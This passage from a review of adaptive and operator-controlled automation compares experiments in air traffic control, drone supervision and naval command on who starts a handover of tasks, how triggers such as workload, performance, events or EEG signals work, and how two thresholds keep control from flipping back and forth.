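Clamann tested whether consent matters when the system starts the change. Forty novices controlled simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge. Their performance on the gauge indicated how much attention they had to spare, and the computer used it to decide when to automate part of the traffic task. In one trial the computer imposed each change, and in the other it suggested the change and the participant had to accept.

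During automated periods, participants controlled traffic better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. This advantage did not depend on which function the computer automated. Clamann had expected instead that having to consider suggestions would interfere with the more demanding mental work, especially when the computer was automating analysis or decisions.

The computer started the change in both trials, so this result is evidence for assisted explicit allocation over implicit allocation, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether operators should have to start changes themselves. It also covers only the periods when automation was on. Participants in the assisted explicit trial could turn down a suggestion that came at a bad moment, so its automated periods may have been those when automation was most useful. It would be fairer to compare performance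 over the whole of each trial.

The kind of work the computer took over also mattered. Clamann's participants did better when the computer gathered information than when it made decisions. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) drew a similar conclusion in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, which used a related simulation with 40 students. The students adapted better to intermittent automation when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or decided what to do.

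*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports that when a system stepped in more often to help with controllers' decisions, participants became more frustrated and less accepting, and their workload ratings did not improve. The researchers recommended that automation help controllers put information together and leave the decisions to them. A designer might reasonably let the system change how it gathers and displays information without the controller's consent, but require consent before it takes over a decision.

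### Supervising several aircraft

In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), each participant supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft, and one of the jobs was to analyse images from the aircraft. Each participant did some trials in which the system set the level of automation for this job according to their performance, and others in which they could change the level themselves at any time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe the experiment in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the US Air Force.

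With operator control, participants were slightly better at a separate change-detection task and slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level themselves kept participants involved and alert to the unexpected, but also took time. They do not report how many people took part or how large the differences were, so it is hard to judge whether the gain would be worth the delay.

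Personality strongly influenced which level of automation participants chose. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the automation acted unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants tended to choose a level at which it needed their consent. Two operators doing the same job with the same controls could therefore choose quite different safeguards. An organization that wants the automation to get consent before certain actions would have to restrict the levels operators can choose.

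The researchers also tested whether their performance trigger worked better than changes at set times. In earlier experiments, participants had done better when the level of automation followed their performance than when it stayed fixed. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, suspected that any change of level might have helped by renewing participants' attention. They divided 24 people into two groups, one whose automation followed performance and one whose automation changed at set times. The groups did not differ significantly in performance.

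With so few people, the experiment could still have missed a useful trigger. The performance group also had significantly more changes of level, so the groups differed in more than timing. The researchers recommended a yoked experiment, which would give both groups the same changes.

### What the pooled results compare

Johnson pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Positive values favour automation whose allocation changes during work.

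| Outcome | Pooled *g* | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of 0.50 means that the average person with changing allocation reports less workload than about 69 percent of the comparison group, which had fixed automation or none. This is a substantial benefit, but Johnson pooled studies in which the operator started the change with studies in which the system did. The pooled figures therefore support letting allocation change during work, but they do not help a designer choose who should start the change.

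Johnson recorded who had authority over the change in each study but reported no separate effects for the different arrangements. The paper recommends that the system start changes and that the operator be able to override them quickly. This may well be good advice, but it is based on Johnson's reading of individual studies, not on the pooled figures.

Even individual comparisons with fixed automation can be hard to interpret. In their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 16 participants an aid that identified targets. In one condition it came on halfway through every mission, and in another it came on at that point only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the icon changes so far. The performance trigger led to better change detection and lower workload. But under high task load, every participant fell below the threshold, so both conditions provided the same aid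 at about the same time. It is unclear what the trigger could have contributed in those missions.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added little direct evidence about performance. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) showed naval experts two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and the human chose among them, but the system went ahead if the human took too long. In the other, the system carried out tasks on its own and the human could intervene once they had begun. Two experts worked through an increasingly urgent scenario, and neither interface was a clear favourite.

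The designers then combined the two arrangements, so that the system needed approval for safety-critical actions but could make routine manoeuvres by itself. Two more experts evaluated the combination, and their preferences also varied with the stage of the decision. The opinions of four experts can help improve a design but cannot show which arrangement is safer.

Other researchers have asked how people feel about the two modes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites work by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves. When the system started it, they sometimes showed reactance, a tendency to resist perceived limits on one's freedom. Similarly, Tausch and Kluge (2020), in *The best task allocation process is to decide on one's own*, found that people imagining factory work with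 a robot reported more autonomy when they had a part in the allocation.

Satisfaction matters because people may switch off or work around a system they resent. But the first SPECTRA trials showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to performance.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) followed people as they repeatedly exchanged roles with an AI system. Only the people could start an exchange, so the study provides no comparison with exchanges started by the system.

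### Why the results conflict

The effort of deciding probably explains much of the disagreement. It depends on how much attention the other tasks need, how hard it is to judge when help would be useful, and how long the help lasts. Bailey's students had the worst combination, a continuous manual task and a button that worked for ten seconds. Sauer's participants managed a slower process. The design of the controls can therefore make explicit allocation look good or bad in an experiment, and a poor result may be a reason to improve the controls rather than to give the decision to the system.

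Inexperience is another possibility, because novices may not know when they are about to be overloaded or what the automation does well. They also have no established routine to fit the decision into. In the first SPECTRA trials, however, only the trainees did better with explicit control, although one might expect experts to gain more from it. Results from students may not carry over to professionals, and the direction of any difference is uncertain.

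Short sessions miss effects that take time to develop. Bailey's students worked for 45 minutes after a 20-minute practice, and their recall of the instruments was still improving at the end. Complacency and the loss of unused skills may take much longer to appear. Johnson found no study that measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term. If the main benefit of explicit allocation is that it keeps people involved, a one-hour experiment will measure the added workload but miss much of that benefit.

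Finally, the effect of a system-started change depends on whether it gives work to the operator or takes it away, as well as on what triggers it. *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* compared two systems that responded to a distracted driver. One took over the steering when the driver looked away. The other steered until the driver looked away, then forced the driver to take over. Drivers reported the lowest workload with the first system, whereas the second moved them abruptly from an easy job to a demanding one. Both systems use implicit allocation, so separate experiments on each could have led to opposite conclusions about implicit allocation as a whole.

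## Making explicit allocation cheap enough to use

The main practical objection to explicit allocation is that deciding who should do a task adds work, and tends to add it when the operator is busiest. A radar controller who wants to hand a conflict to a computer has to notice the conflict, judge whether the computer can resolve it, check that the solution will not upset plans for other aircraft, and make the transfer in time. By then the controller may have done most of the work. Bailey's students had a much simpler decision to make, but still did worse on one task than partners who had no decision to make.

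Designers have tried to reduce the effort of explicit allocation in several ways. Some let operators hand over work in the units they already divide it into, or in larger units that need fewer decisions. Others let operators prepare handovers in advance, or have the system propose a handover that the operator only has to accept or refuse. The effort usually moves to another time or another person, or turns into checking, and rarely disappears.

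### Letting controllers define the problem

Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, explain that SAINTEX, the computer in the SPECTRA trials, could hinder controllers by treating two aircraft as a separate conflict when the controller saw a problem involving three. Transferring conflicts more quickly would not have fixed this mismatch.

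Before designing AMANDA, the successor to SPECTRA, the researchers studied how controllers share work with each other. Six teams of professional controllers from the Bordeaux control centre handled simulated traffic with no automation. Each team had one planning controller and two radar controllers. The researchers divided the aircraft between the two radar controllers, and neither could give orders to the other's aircraft, so the two had to cooperate on any conflict that involved one aircraft from each.

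When these controllers disagreed, one of them usually imposed a decision (58 percent of cases) or gave way (19 percent). They negotiated in the other 23 percent, and about three-quarters of those negotiations concerned strategy, such as which aircraft should pass behind which. One team that exchanged a lot of information early in each conflict had few disagreements later, while another that said little at first had to sort out its differences when the aircraft were already getting close.

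Negotiation is hard to automate, since a computer needs explicit explanations where two controllers can make do with a few words. AMANDA avoids much of the difficulty by leaving the strategy to people and giving the machine the calculation. Suppose that two flights, AFR124 and BAW456, are converging at the same altitude:

1. The controller marks the two aircraft as one problem, called a *cluster*. The controller decides which aircraft belong in it, and can include others that limit the options.
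2. The controller gives the outline of a solution, called a *directive*: make AFR124 go behind BAW456. The directive does not specify the angle or the time of the turn.
3. AMANDA's calculating tool, STAR, works out a set of trajectories that fit the directive. It selects one by criteria such as the distance between the aircraft, the number of instructions and the size of the detour, and displays it as timed instructions, for example to turn AFR124 30 degrees left at 22:35.
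4. STAR checks the new trajectory against the other traffic. If the turn would bring AFR124 too close to a third aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning.
5. The controller adds a constraint, such as a limit on where AFR124 may turn. Alternatively, the controller can write a directive for the third aircraft, or tell STAR to ignore it and deal with it personally.
6. The controller orders STAR to carry out the solution. STAR checks for new conflicts again before it sends each instruction.

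The warning in step 4 can mean that the controller has overlooked the third aircraft, or has planned for it but not yet entered the plan. STAR cannot distinguish these cases, so a controller who enters a plan piece by piece may get warnings about problems that the next piece would solve. Debernard and colleagues describe a more basic difficulty with delegation. Controllers normally start with a rough idea and refine it as the situation becomes clearer, but the machine needs an explicit strategy, sometimes before the controller would have settled on one.

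### What AMANDA saved and what it added

Three pairs of professional controllers tested AMANDA, each over two days. The scenarios lasted 45 minutes and contained twice the usual number of aircraft. Each pair worked once with STAR disconnected, leaving only the display on which they could mark clusters and directives for each other. They also worked with STAR under two divisions of labour. In both, the planning controller marked the clusters and the radar controller decided whether to delegate the solution to STAR. The planning controller chose the strategy in one, and the radar controller chose it in the other.

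| | Planning controller chose the strategy | Radar controller chose the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters given a directive or timed instruction | 85% | 65% |
| Solutions delegated to STAR | 41% | 56% |
| Workload (TLX) compared with STAR disconnected | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Radar controller's activity compared with STAR disconnected | About the same | Higher |

The tool did not reduce the radar controller's activity under either division. When the planning controller chose the strategy, the radar controller gave fewer orders to aircraft but did correspondingly more to manage the display. When the radar controller also had to choose the strategy, they had more to do than without STAR. Delegation therefore avoided adding to the radar controller's work only when someone else prepared it. This is consistent with the second version of SPECTRA, in which radar controllers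 preferred to leave allocation to their planning colleagues, and it is similarly doubtful whether a planning controller in a real control centre would have the time.

Radar controllers delegated a larger share of solutions when they had chosen the strategy themselves, perhaps because they trusted their own plans more. But they left STAR to finish the job more often when the planning controller had chosen the strategy, delegating 30 percent of two-aircraft problems and 45 percent of three-aircraft problems completely. SAINTEX could not handle three-aircraft problems, so this is the best evidence in the trial that controllers will hand over complicated work if they can define it themselves.

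Complete delegation was still uncommon, at 24 percent of delegated solutions overall. Typically, STAR sent the first turn, and the controller sent the aircraft back to its route before STAR would have. STAR waited longer because it kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, twice the standard of 6. Debernard and colleagues interpret the early interventions as a sign that controllers were monitoring the conflicts properly. They probably were, but delegating a manoeuvre does not free much of a controller's attention if they still have to watch for the right moment to end it. A smaller separation margin might have freed more of their attention.

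With three pairs, the researchers could not get reliable statistics for most measures. They also had no condition with ordinary equipment, since even the runs without STAR used the new display. Controllers coped with twice the normal traffic, a result the researchers emphasize, but they did so with STAR disconnected too, and in two-thirds of comparisons they used 1 to 2 percent less fuel that way. AMANDA had solved much of the problem of what to hand over, but controllers found the interface awkward, and the researchers concluded that the next version had to reduce the number of steps needed to enter a directive.

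### Handing over whole flights

A controller can give a computer an entire flight without describing a strategy. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue for this approach because dividing a problem by function makes the person and the machine work in series. A controller who receives a proposed solution has to analyse the situation again to judge it, which can take longer than finding a solution unaided. If each has full control of separate flights, they can work in parallel. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, is developing a system in which a computer would handle routine flights and controllers would handle complex ones.

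Six Maastricht controllers each tried the idea in a simulator for 90 minutes. As each aircraft approached, its colour on the screen suggested whether the controller or the computer should take it. The controller decided, and could reverse the decision at any time. The suggestions followed a different rule for each controller. One rule, for example, assigned flights by sector, and another gave the computer only flights that needed little change of altitude.

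Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. They paid more attention to the traffic around a flight, because a single automated flight among many manual ones added uncertainty. The one who tried to follow the suggestions had noticed that they assigned a whole sector to the computer, and found a lone manual flight in a mostly automated area hard to handle. Three of the six controllers rejected allocation by sector outright. The computer's suggestions did not save any decisions for these controllers, who still worked out the allocation themselves.

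The controllers delegated readily, and the computer had control for 77 percent of the flight time. But the controllers still issued 51 percent of the instructions. The computer could resolve conflicts only by changing altitude and could not offer an aircraft a shortcut, so controllers often took a flight, gave it one instruction, and handed it back. Of the flights that were transferred, 43 percent spent less than a minute with the controller. The scheme often required two or three decisions per flight instead of the one it should have needed.

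This may explain why the controllers' workload ratings did not fall as the share of automated flights rose. The ratings also had little room to fall, because fairly light traffic and the absence of radio communication kept them low throughout. One controller, who had given the computer almost every flight, took many back after about an hour. The controller called this a test of the automation, but De Rooij, Tisza and Borst suspect boredom.

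After the run, all six controllers estimated the share of flight time they had delegated, and their estimates were within eight percentage points of the actual share. This is an encouraging sign that people remember what they have delegated when they do it themselves. But a controller could estimate the total correctly and still be wrong about whether they or the automation was handling a particular aircraft at a given moment, which is the mistake that matters for safety.

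Dividing traffic by flight has its own decomposition problem because flights interact. If a manual flight and an automated one are in conflict, either the controller or the computer has to resolve it. In the experiment, the controller was responsible for all such conflicts, on the grounds that the computer would have no information about the controller's plans. But the controller may know less about the automated flight than about the manual one, and may need extra time to understand it.

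*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) brings together later experiments aimed at finding a better basis for the suggestions. In one, controllers rated the complexity of single flights added to real traffic pictures. Their individual ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights. The ratings depended mainly on how close a flight would come to others. A system could therefore suggest an allocation for the clearest cases without learning each controller's preferences. The controller would probably still have to decide on the flights in between.

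The final experiment gave the computer more abilities and compared two ways of suggesting an allocation. Controllers preferred suggestions based on interactions between flights to those based on traffic flows, and the interaction-based scheme was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the computer should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, so that fewer mixed conflicts arise.

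Handing over a flight is much quicker than entering a directive, but the machine must be able to do everything the flight needs. AMANDA's tool could be less capable because the controller supplied the strategy. Whole-flight allocation therefore suits traffic in which many aircraft cross the airspace without affecting each other. When most aircraft interact, a controller would have to either accept many mixed conflicts or hand over nearly every flight.

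### Calling prepared plans and setting standing rules

Operators can also do much of the work of delegation in advance. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea in Playbook, an approach named after the book of moves a sports team learns before a game. The team can start a complicated move with one word because every player already knows it. In Playbook, a *play* is a goal and the methods the automation may use to reach it.

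For example, someone supervising several uncrewed aircraft might call a play for searching an area and let the automation select the aircraft and plan their routes. The operator can also specify some details, such as which aircraft to use and where they must not fly. Specifying more makes the result more predictable, but the order takes longer to give, so a busy operator can save time by accepting more uncertainty. A play resembles an AMANDA directive, except that the operator and the designers have agreed on most of the outline beforehand.

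Parasuraman, Miller and others tested a simple version in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which each participant directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants performed best when they could combine automated plays with direct control of individual robots. However, they rated their workload slightly higher when they had both options, presumably because they had to choose between the two methods as well as use them. The result favours keeping a manual option alongside the plays, even though operators then save less effort by delegating.

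Plays save effort only in situations that someone foresaw. An operator facing something new has to adapt a play, which may take as long as giving detailed orders, or use one that does not quite fit. Operators also need training and practice to remember what each play allows the automation to do. If they forget, they may call a play for its main effect and be surprised by what else the automation does.

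A *standing rule* goes further, because the operator does not have to call anything when the time comes. In Parasuraman's military example, operators define the conditions for starting automation while planning the mission, so they do not have to make the decision during the busiest period. But they give up control of when the change occurs. A crew might reasonably ask for automatic target identification whenever several vehicles need attention, and then find that it starts during a manoeuvre they wanted to direct themselves. Standing rules should therefore be few, easy to cancel, and set to expire at the end of a mission or shift, so that nobody inherits a rule they did not set.

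Gloria Calhoun made a general case for leaving such choices to operators in a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. Kidwell's experiment with uncrewed aircraft modestly supports her case, but participants could change the level of automation at any time, so it does not show whether they would have done as well with rules they had set in advance.

### Letting the system propose the handover

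The remaining way to reduce the effort of explicit allocation is to have the system look for work it could take over and the operator respond. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as a hybrid scheme in which either the assistant or the controllers can start a change.

CODA's three modes differ in how much of this work they leave to the controller. In Manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs, so the controller does all the work of finding and transferring tasks. In Proactive-Light, the controller only has to respond to each recommendation, and in Proactive-Strong, only to those they want to veto.

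To keep responses quick, the interface shows a task that the assistant has offered to take between the controller's column and the assistant's, where it is easy to accept or refuse. Controllers can also make one decision for several tasks that belong to the same flight or are of the same type. Without such grouping, an assistant that proposes many small tasks could take up more time than it saves.

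Decomposition is a problem here too, because whether a task suits the assistant depends on the task's purpose. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. A controller may also delay a routine instruction on purpose, for instance to keep options open for the order in which aircraft will arrive. The assistant cannot detect this intention, so it may offer to do the task at once, which gives the controller the extra work of refusing.

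Controllers who reviewed the prototype found its five-second veto period too short. At the last workshop, controllers suggested that ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and that they should be able to take back any task the assistant had not started. Only two controllers attended, so these figures are a starting point for tests. The right length will also depend on how busy the controller is. A longer period makes the veto more useful but delays the help, so a system that waits fifteen seconds before every small task may be of little use in a traffic peak.

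The same controllers warned that they would not want to lose time checking the assistant's work. This limits the approach, because an operator has to check a proposal to approve it responsibly. Checking a change of transponder code may take only a moment, but checking a proposed solution to a conflict may require the same analysis as resolving it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst raise this objection to dividing work by function. Proposals therefore save the most time on tasks that are quick to check but tedious to do.

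### What happened when controllers used CODA

The project measured CODA's effects on performance in a trial in Madrid in March 2025, rather than in the workshops. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes the trial. Four controllers handled realistic simulated traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of the small tasks in the design. At the lower of its two levels of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the system automatically assigned selected flights to the computer, and the controller could take them back.

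Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Controllers found the system's allocations logical, but their mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the time they needed to learn the system and to having to monitor the aircraft the computer was managing. There was also no measurable effect on how many aircraft could pass through the airspace.

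CODA's public summary is more favourable, listing improvements in workload as well as in stress and fatigue. It also covers a concept workshop and an earlier small simulation, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, designers should not count on lower workload. The lack of a clear reduction also fits the Maastricht experiment, in which delegating more flights did not lower workload ratings.

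Four controllers are too few to establish any of these effects, and Bonelli does not compare the level that required approval with the level that allowed only a veto. The trial therefore does not show how much effort controllers save when they no longer have to approve each proposal, or whether they then miss more unsuitable allocations. To find out, researchers would have to give the same controllers the same proposals at both levels, including some that are plainly wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the controllers stop.

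### Choosing a remedy and noticing when it fails

A designer can combine these remedies, for example by letting the system propose a prepared plan. Each remedy has drawbacks, and operators' behaviour can show when these have become too serious.

| Remedy | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator defines the problem and outlines a solution | Someone has to enter the strategy, and may not have time | Operators act more often than they do without the tool, or finish most delegated jobs by hand |
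| Operator hands over whole flights | The machine must do everything a flight needs, and mixed conflicts arise | Operators keep taking flights back to give a single instruction |
| Operator calls a prepared plan | Training, and a poor fit with situations nobody foresaw | Operators correct most plans after calling them |
| Operator sets a standing rule | No control over the moment of change | Operators are surprised when their own rule takes effect |
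| System proposes and waits for approval | An interruption and a check for every proposal | Proposals pile up unanswered, or operators approve obvious mistakes |
| System starts the change and allows a veto | The operator must notice and object in time | Operators take work back after the veto period, or let obvious mistakes through |

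## Setting the trigger for implicit allocation and deciding when consent can be skipped

When a system can start a change of allocation itself, the designer has to choose a *trigger*, the measured condition that makes the system act, and decide whether the system should wait for the operator's consent. The trigger can be a prediction of what the operator will do next, an estimate of how busy the operator is, a drop in performance, an event, or a signal from the operator's body. Some AI systems also use the model's confidence in its own answer.

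### Predicting what the operator will do next

A computer that could predict the operator's next task could take a different one without discussion. Greenstein and Revesman simulated this arrangement and one in which the operator told the computer their plans. The value of prediction depended on the model's accuracy and on how the computer used the predictions to choose its tasks. The value of telling the computer depended on how much of the operator's time it took.

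Even a modestly accurate model improved the system's performance. This may be because the computer often needs only to avoid the operator's next task. If a controller has six conflicts to resolve and the computer predicts that the controller will start with the most urgent, the computer can start with the least urgent, even if it predicts the order of the rest incorrectly.

More ambitious programs try to infer the operator's intentions. In a method that Inagaki describes, the program compares the operator's actions with stored scripts for known activities. If no script fits, it looks for a plan that would explain the actions in terms of known goals, and it passes anything still unexplained to an error monitor. But an unexplained action may be a mistake or a sensible response to something the designers did not foresee. Inagaki also warns that a model of the operator can lead to surprises if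 it does not match the individual or does not follow changes in how that person works. Asking operators about their plans avoids this problem but gives them more to do.

### Estimating how busy the operator is

In 1977 Rouse proposed keeping the operator's workload near an optimal level. In practice this means setting an upper limit, above which the machine takes work from the operator. It also means setting a lower limit, below which the machine gives work back, because people with too little to do stop paying attention. The overload rule in the first SPECTRA trials had only an upper limit.

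In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe a system for the command centres of Dutch naval ships that estimates demand without measuring the operator. It uses the share of time the operator is occupied, the difficulty of the work, and the number of switches between tasks. They cite a guideline that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80 percent of the available time. The system works out all three factors from the *tracks* on the display, each of which represents an aircraft or vessel. More tracks mean more time occupied and more switching, and unknown, suspect or hostile tracks mean harder work.

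To test the idea, 18 students monitored simulated traffic with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload on a five-point scale, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Counting tracks can distinguish a quiet period from a very busy one. But because the steps between scenarios were large and both counts rose together, the experiment does not show where to put the ceiling or how much weight to give each factor.

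A demand estimate also leaves out differences between operators. Inagaki points out that an algorithm built for an average operator will suit neither someone with plenty of spare capacity nor someone already at their limit.

### Waiting for performance to fall

Performance reflects both the demands of the work and the state of the person doing it. Its main weakness as a trigger is that help comes late, after performance has already fallen. Experimenters often get an earlier warning from a second, less important task, such as the gauge in Clamann's experiment, where performance suffers first. De Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial extra task unworkable outside the laboratory.

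De Greef and Arciszewski looked for a measure within the real work instead. In their design, the operator and the machine each keep their own interpretation of every track, and the system alerts the operator to important differences. A growing number of differences, or slower reactions to the alerts, suggests that the operator is falling behind. But there are few alerts per minute and reaction times vary widely, so neither measure is reliable by itself. They therefore propose combining both with the estimate of demand.

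They had eight Dutch naval officers and assistants test a version that relied mainly on performance. Participants performed clearly better under high workload with adaptation than without it, but their ratings of workload and trust did not differ. Because the comparison was with no adaptation, the result doesn't show that the trigger's timing was good.

Performance is also a poor guide to when the machine should give a task back, because the operator has no performance to measure while the machine is doing the task. A designer who uses a performance trigger to start automation therefore needs another condition to end it.

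### Responding to events

An event is the easiest trigger to build because the system does not have to measure the operator. In the naval design, the system intervenes if a track comes within a set distance of the ship before the crew has identified it. De Greef and Arciszewski treat this as a safety net, separate from help with overload, because an operator with plenty of time can still be distracted and miss something.

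Events can also determine how much authority the machine has. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, as Inagaki describes it, uses a small set of rules to choose between three modes. In the first, the operator controls everything. In the second, the system prepares the weapon, but a person must press the fire button. In the third, the ship defends itself without operator action, because a person might not be able to respond in time.

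An event is weak evidence that the operator needs help, because the same event may overload one person and leave another with time to spare. An event trigger also provides no help when someone becomes overloaded for a reason the designer did not list.

### Reading body signals

A system can record signals from the body continuously, even when the operator is only watching. Two experiments used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of air traffic controllers, as Bailey and colleagues had done with students. In one, the system gave controllers help when they seemed overloaded. In the other, it took help away when they seemed inattentive.

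The first study, *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016), tested 12 student air traffic controllers near the end of their training. Each student worked three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, and a program learned to tell the two apart from the student's EEG. In an offline test it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. During the experiment, the program averaged its workload index over 30 seconds and compared the average with a single threshold set for that student. When the average was above the threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that did not concern the sector, showed only critical alerts, and highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio.

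The help came on significantly more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic. Students reacted faster with the help than without it, though the difference was barely significant, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The study had no run in which the simplified screen stayed on throughout or came on at random, so the EEG trigger may have contributed little to the improvement.

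The system also changed only the display and did not take over any task. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) argue that earlier accounts of adaptive systems focused too much on reallocating work, when a system can also change how much detail it presents, or present information by sound instead of sight. An uncertain trigger is well suited to changes like these, because an unnecessary change usually disrupts the operator little.

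*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the second experiment, in which 14 professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic near Munich airport. The traffic was so highly automated that they had to act only in a conflict or emergency. In one 45-minute run, the automation stayed at this level. In the other, the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes and reduced the automation if vigilance had mostly been low. The controller then had to accept flights and resolve conflicts by hand, while the screen highlighted aircraft they had not looked at and displayed questions about the traffic.

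By the EEG measure, controllers spent 60 percent of the time in low vigilance with fixed automation and 39 percent with adaptive automation. They also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation. But the program was trained on a calibration session, using the first five minutes, when controllers had to answer two questions about the traffic, as its example of high vigilance and the last five, when they only watched, as its example of low vigilance. It may have detected activity as much as alertness. In that case, giving controllers manual work and more questions would have raised their scores at any time.

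Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition in which the automation changed at random times, which would have tested whether the timing mattered. They also could not measure whether more vigilant controllers performed better, because the automation did nearly all the work.

Body signals have two further weaknesses, according to de Greef and Arciszewski. The signals lag, because the body reacts after workload has started to rise. They can also indicate strain in someone who is performing well through extra effort.

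### From detecting a state to knowing that help will work

A trigger based on the operator's state depends on a chain of assumptions. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that each needs its own evidence. A sensor may detect a real change, but fatigue, stress and productive effort can all produce similar signals. Overload may not lead to harm, and even when harm is likely, a particular intervention may fail to prevent it or may create a new problem. A forecast usually assumes that conditions will continue as they are, so it cannot predict what will happen once the system changes them.

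Vogl illustrates this with a hypothetical pilot flying an instrument approach by hand. A minute before the aircraft is due to line up with the runway, the pilot's body shows signs of effort, but the flight path is accurate and radio replies are prompt. The system does nothing, because effort is normal at this stage. Then the pilot's gaze narrows to a small part of the display, replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift. The system still cannot determine whether the cause is fatigue or overload, but it can forecast that the aircraft is likely to stray too far from its path within 30 seconds.

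The system responds by postponing an unimportant reminder that would have appeared during the manoeuvre. It does not take control, because a forecast of trouble is not evidence that taking control would help. Postponing the reminder is easy to reverse, and in this example, the designers have already tested its effects under similar conditions.

Vogl also requires a plan for missing evidence, so that if a sensor fails, the system treats the risk as unknown rather than low. A system that keeps updating an operator's baseline can also come to treat growing fatigue as normal. These precautions are sensible, but Vogl's scheme is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions than a simpler trigger.

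Some evidence suggests that a sensitive trigger can fire too often. *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* (Lagu, Landry and Yoo, 2013) compared triggers based on heart rate with triggers based on performance. Vogl reports that the heart-rate triggers caused more reallocations, while the benefits varied by task. An operator has to keep track of every reallocation, so a trigger that fires more often has to provide more benefit to be worthwhile.

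### Stopping control from flipping back and forth

A trigger needs a rule for ending a change in allocation as well as starting it, and using a single threshold for both works badly. Suppose that accepting flights from a neighbouring sector takes up 10 percent of a controller's time, and that a computer can do this task instead. Once a minute, a program estimates how much of the controller's time is occupied. With one threshold, the computer has the task whenever the estimate is above 80 percent. With two, the computer takes the task above 80 percent and gives it back below 65 percent.

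| Minute | Controller's load if doing everything | One threshold: actual load | Who has the job next | Two thresholds: actual load | Who has the job next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | Controller | 78% | Controller |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | Computer | 82% | Computer |
| 3 | 81% | 71% | Controller | 71% | Computer |
| 4 | 83% | 83% | Computer | 73% | Computer |
| 5 | 82% | 72% | Controller | 72% | Computer |
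| 6 | 79% | 79% | Controller | 69% | Computer |
| 7 | 74% | 74% | Controller | 64% | Controller |

The job switches between the controller and the computer four times with one threshold and twice with two. Most of the switching happens because the automation lowers the controller's load. When the computer takes the job, the load drops by 10 points and falls back under the threshold, so the computer returns the job and the load rises again. This would happen even if traffic were steady. The gap between the thresholds must therefore be at least 10 points, the amount of relief the automation provides here. The other 5 points allow for errors in the estimate.

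A sudden spike or dip could still carry the estimate across both thresholds, so the system can keep each new allocation for a minimum time, such as two minutes. Without separate thresholds, a minimum time would only slow the switching between allocations. Operators and emergency triggers should be able to override the minimum time.

The right minimum length depends on the task. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Another experiment he cites found no such disruption in managing a flight.

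The experiment on distracted driving by Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) used different conditions for switching automated steering on and off. In its backup mode, the car took over steering once the driver had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds, and returned it after the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. A bar on the dashboard turned yellow 1.4 seconds before the car returned control. The car's largest deviation from the centre of the lane was typically 1.67 metres in this mode, compared with 2.49 metres when drivers always steered themselves.

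These timings did not suit everyone. Some drivers glanced so quickly between the road and the CD player they were operating that they never looked away long enough to get help. A few experienced unexpected switches, perhaps because the eye tracker had failed to detect their eyes.

### Why most alarms may be false

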